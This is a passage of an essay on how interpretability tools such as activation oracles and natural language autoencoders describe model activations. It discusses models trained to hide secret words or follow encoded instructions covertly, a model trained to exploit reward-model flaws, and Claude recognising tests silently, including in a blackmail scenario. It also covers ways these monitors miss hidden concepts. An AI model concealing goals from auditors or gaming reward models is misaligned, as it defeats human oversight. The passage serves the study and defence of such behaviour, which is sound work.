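On Millikan's theory, the accidental Llama's states would have no content, because nothing ever selected them. Shea, as Landau and Keren describe his view, thinks Swampman would have no settled content at first but could acquire it by learning from feedback. Without training, the accidental Llama might never acquire settled content. An ordinary download, however, can plausibly share the original's history, because its numbers were copied from Llama's. On both theories, two exact duplicates can differ in content, so content isn't intrinsic even to the whole network.

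When a label names something in the world, its content may depend on the network's surroundings as well as its history. Chalmers thinks that mental states also have "narrow" content, which depends only on a system's internal states. The narrow content of "water" might be something like "the clear liquid around here". For the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, it might be "the bridge that people call by this name". A duplicate of Claude could share that content in a world where nobody had built the bridge.

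Which version is right doesn't matter for predicting or steering a model, because the accidental Llama would behave exactly like the original. The versions differ on which networks can misrepresent something. If both networks chose "wave" for the man with the children, Millikan could say that a state in the original had misrepresented him as plural, but not that any state in the copy had.

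## What does a model that puts activations into words add?

Llama's later layers respond to an activation without describing it, while a feature label summarises in words what one feature does across many texts. Researchers have recently trained language models to take in activations from a single text and describe them in English, or answer questions about them. These models are usually modified copies of the network that produced the activations, so they resemble both an explainer and that network's later layers.

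### Asking an oracle

Pan and colleagues set out the basic idea in 2024 in *LatentQA*, where they trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general versions, which work like this:

1. A researcher runs the original network on a text, such as a film review, and saves three activations from one layer.
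2. She gives the oracle a prompt with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle doesn't receive the review.
3. After the oracle's second layer, software adds each saved activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle writes an answer.

The addition in step 3 is

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

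This rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so the oracle receives the direction of each activation but not its original length. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer method that feeds activations from every layer into the corresponding layers of the oracle, so nobody has to choose a single layer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a chatbot's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions from existing classification datasets, and some were exercises in predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. The correct answers all came from the text, because nobody has a list of correct descriptions of activations. A researcher who asks the oracle what a network is hiding relies on it to generalise far beyond these examples.

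Karvonen and colleagues tested this on networks that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to help a user guess a word such as "moon" without using it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the network. In another task, Llama 3.3 70B followed encoded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the best method that used only the network's text outputs did better than the oracle.

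### Where an answer can come from

As with decoding from the retina, an oracle that recovers the words of a review can itself infer from them that the review is positive, even if the original network never computed its sentiment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training networks on invented facts about 100 fictional people. They then took activations from the prompt "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for her favourite food. The prompt didn't contain the answer, and the oracle had never encountered the facts. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open-source networks, compared with about 5% when an untrained copy of the network took its place, and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the activations contribute something that the prompt doesn't, but not much. The open-source networks themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked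 directly, although they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

An oracle can also take its answer from the question. If we ask whether a network represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the activation at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% either way. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a made-up story about memorable brand names.

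*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for one such effect by asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed, in case the oracle favours the last option. Asking the same question about an unrelated activation would show how often the oracle gives that answer anyway. Some answers are too vague for any control to help. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the oracles' free-text answers in one set of safety tests were too generic to check.

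### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method doesn't involve a question. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the original network. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation $h$ into a short description. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. They report the fraction of variance explained,

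$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $\bar{h}$ is the average one. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1.

They first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate rebuilding, which raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. The score doesn't require readable English, and without the summaries, some early runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose. In the final versions, paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on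 the ordinary meaning of the words.

A verbaliser could also score well by quoting the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. On average, its descriptions contained a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. In the same paper, a reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Most of the full system's score can therefore be reached without the activation as input, and some of the rest may come from earlier parts of the text.

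In *natural language autoencoders*, a post for general readers, Anthropic counts an explanation as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description only has to identify the activation to meet this standard. They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the first part. Replacing the second with a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the reconstruction score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

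Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had partly tested this by deleting claims about the input text from descriptions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text also hurt it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this if the score rewards closeness instead of truth. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training while the score rose, which supports their argument.

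Editing a description is a better test of whether it captures something the network uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to Opus's own activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a second experiment, Opus gave even numbers because its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but point out that it might be a representation of the instructions and not a belief about them.

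In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction, rather than descriptions of it. Anyone can check a text by running the original network on it. Feng's model wrote texts that activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features held out from its training. Somebody still has to decide what the texts have in common, and the label for the "Hates" feature went wrong at that step.

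### Translation and its object

Savan suggested that Peirce should have called the interpretant the "translatant", because it translates one sign into another. A natural language autoencoder fits this reading unusually well. Its score works like back-translation, in which one person translates an English text into Polish and another translates it back. Back-translation reveals omissions well, but two translators who share a misunderstanding can still recover the original. Similarly, the verbaliser and reconstructor could easily learn matching errors because they train together.

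An accurate description of a model's activations can be false about the world, just as a good translation of a false statement is also false. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations from well before the reply referred to the user as a Russian speaker, though nothing obvious in the prompt suggested this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language. It appears that Opus mistakenly represented the user as a Russian speaker and that the descriptions reported this correctly.

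In Peirce's terms, a description can have the user or the activation as its object, depending on whether we treat it as part of the labelling triad or the reporting triad. This makes some supposed errors hard to judge. According to one description, a passage on Korean history mentioned a chronicle called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The researchers counted this as false because the title wasn't in the passage. But Opus may have been predicting that the title would come up, in which case the verbaliser detected that prediction and wrongly described it as a mention. Checking the passage can't show whether this happened or the verbaliser invented the title.

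### From an activation to a judgement

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used these descriptions to investigate whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. They generated a description for each of 50 random tokens per response. In a test that gives Opus an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Opus's written reasoning did, apparently because few of the sampled tokens were near a remark expressing it. Even descriptions of tokens next to such remarks didn't mention the suspicion.

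The verbaliser can add its own inferences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that it adds less than a model reading the whole transcript would, because it receives only one activation at a time.

Another model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as "aware" if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But because each transcript had 50 descriptions, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would still flag about 5% of transcripts, if its errors were independent. The actual error rate seems to have been low, since the method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned being tested.

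The last step is a researcher's conclusion that Opus believed it was being tested. The measure fell when the team made the prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they steered Opus towards or away from awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely tracked how artificial a prompt looked would respond the same way. Telling the two apart would require evidence about how Opus uses the state, such as whether it behaves more cautiously when told that a realistic prompt is a test.

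### When an oracle doesn't name the word

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026), Bersia and Gaintseva reported that an oracle can fail to name a concept that remains detectable inside it. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained oracles with the same recipe and questions, changing only which network supplied the activations. The oracle trained on the network hiding "leaf" became worse, not better, at finding "leaf".

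| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 94% | 99% |
| A network hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A network hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for networks fine-tuned only to give helpful clues. For networks trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller. Some activations came from responses containing clues, so an oracle might have inferred the secret from the text it recovered. Every oracle had the same clues, which makes the 35% more striking.

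A linear probe on the oracle's late layers could identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance, but the oracle's output layer often ranked the word low. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the word became more likely again. They also trained networks to hide both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the opposite.

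A likely explanation is that the oracle learned to omit "leaf" because every activation in its training carried some trace of it, while the correct answers were about other things. The study doesn't establish the exact mechanism, and it covers only one base model and five artificial secrets.

An oracle's failure to name a word can be weak evidence that a network isn't hiding it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a network is hiding "leaf", and that no oracle would name the word if the network weren't hiding it. If an oracle with 94% accuracy doesn't name it, the probability falls to $0.06/1.06$, or about 6%. If the oracle has 35% accuracy, the probability falls only to $0.65/1.65$, or about 39%. An auditor who doesn't know the oracle's accuracy for this particular secret can't tell which figure applies. The oracles also tended to give wrong words confidently, so discarding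 uncertain answers wouldn't necessarily help.

The obvious precaution is to use a verbaliser trained on the original network. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that NLAs trained this way also work on lightly fine-tuned versions, with little loss in variance explained. In one audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead built their NLA from the audited network, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit flaws described in an invented Oxford study. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the study, but the verbaliser had inherited the audited network's knowledge of it, so the name could have come from either the activation or the verbaliser. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku would help to distinguish these sources. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer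 mentioned some of the network's specific biases but not the idea of exploiting a reward model.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that, as of December, Anthropic was finding it tractable to translate activations into text but difficult to give a complete account of a network's mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such translation tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are becoming more important because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can follow up a suspicious report from a monitor, as they did with the Russian replies, but they have no such lead when the monitor reports nothing. Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest testing the monitor on known secrets before trusting the lack of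 a report.
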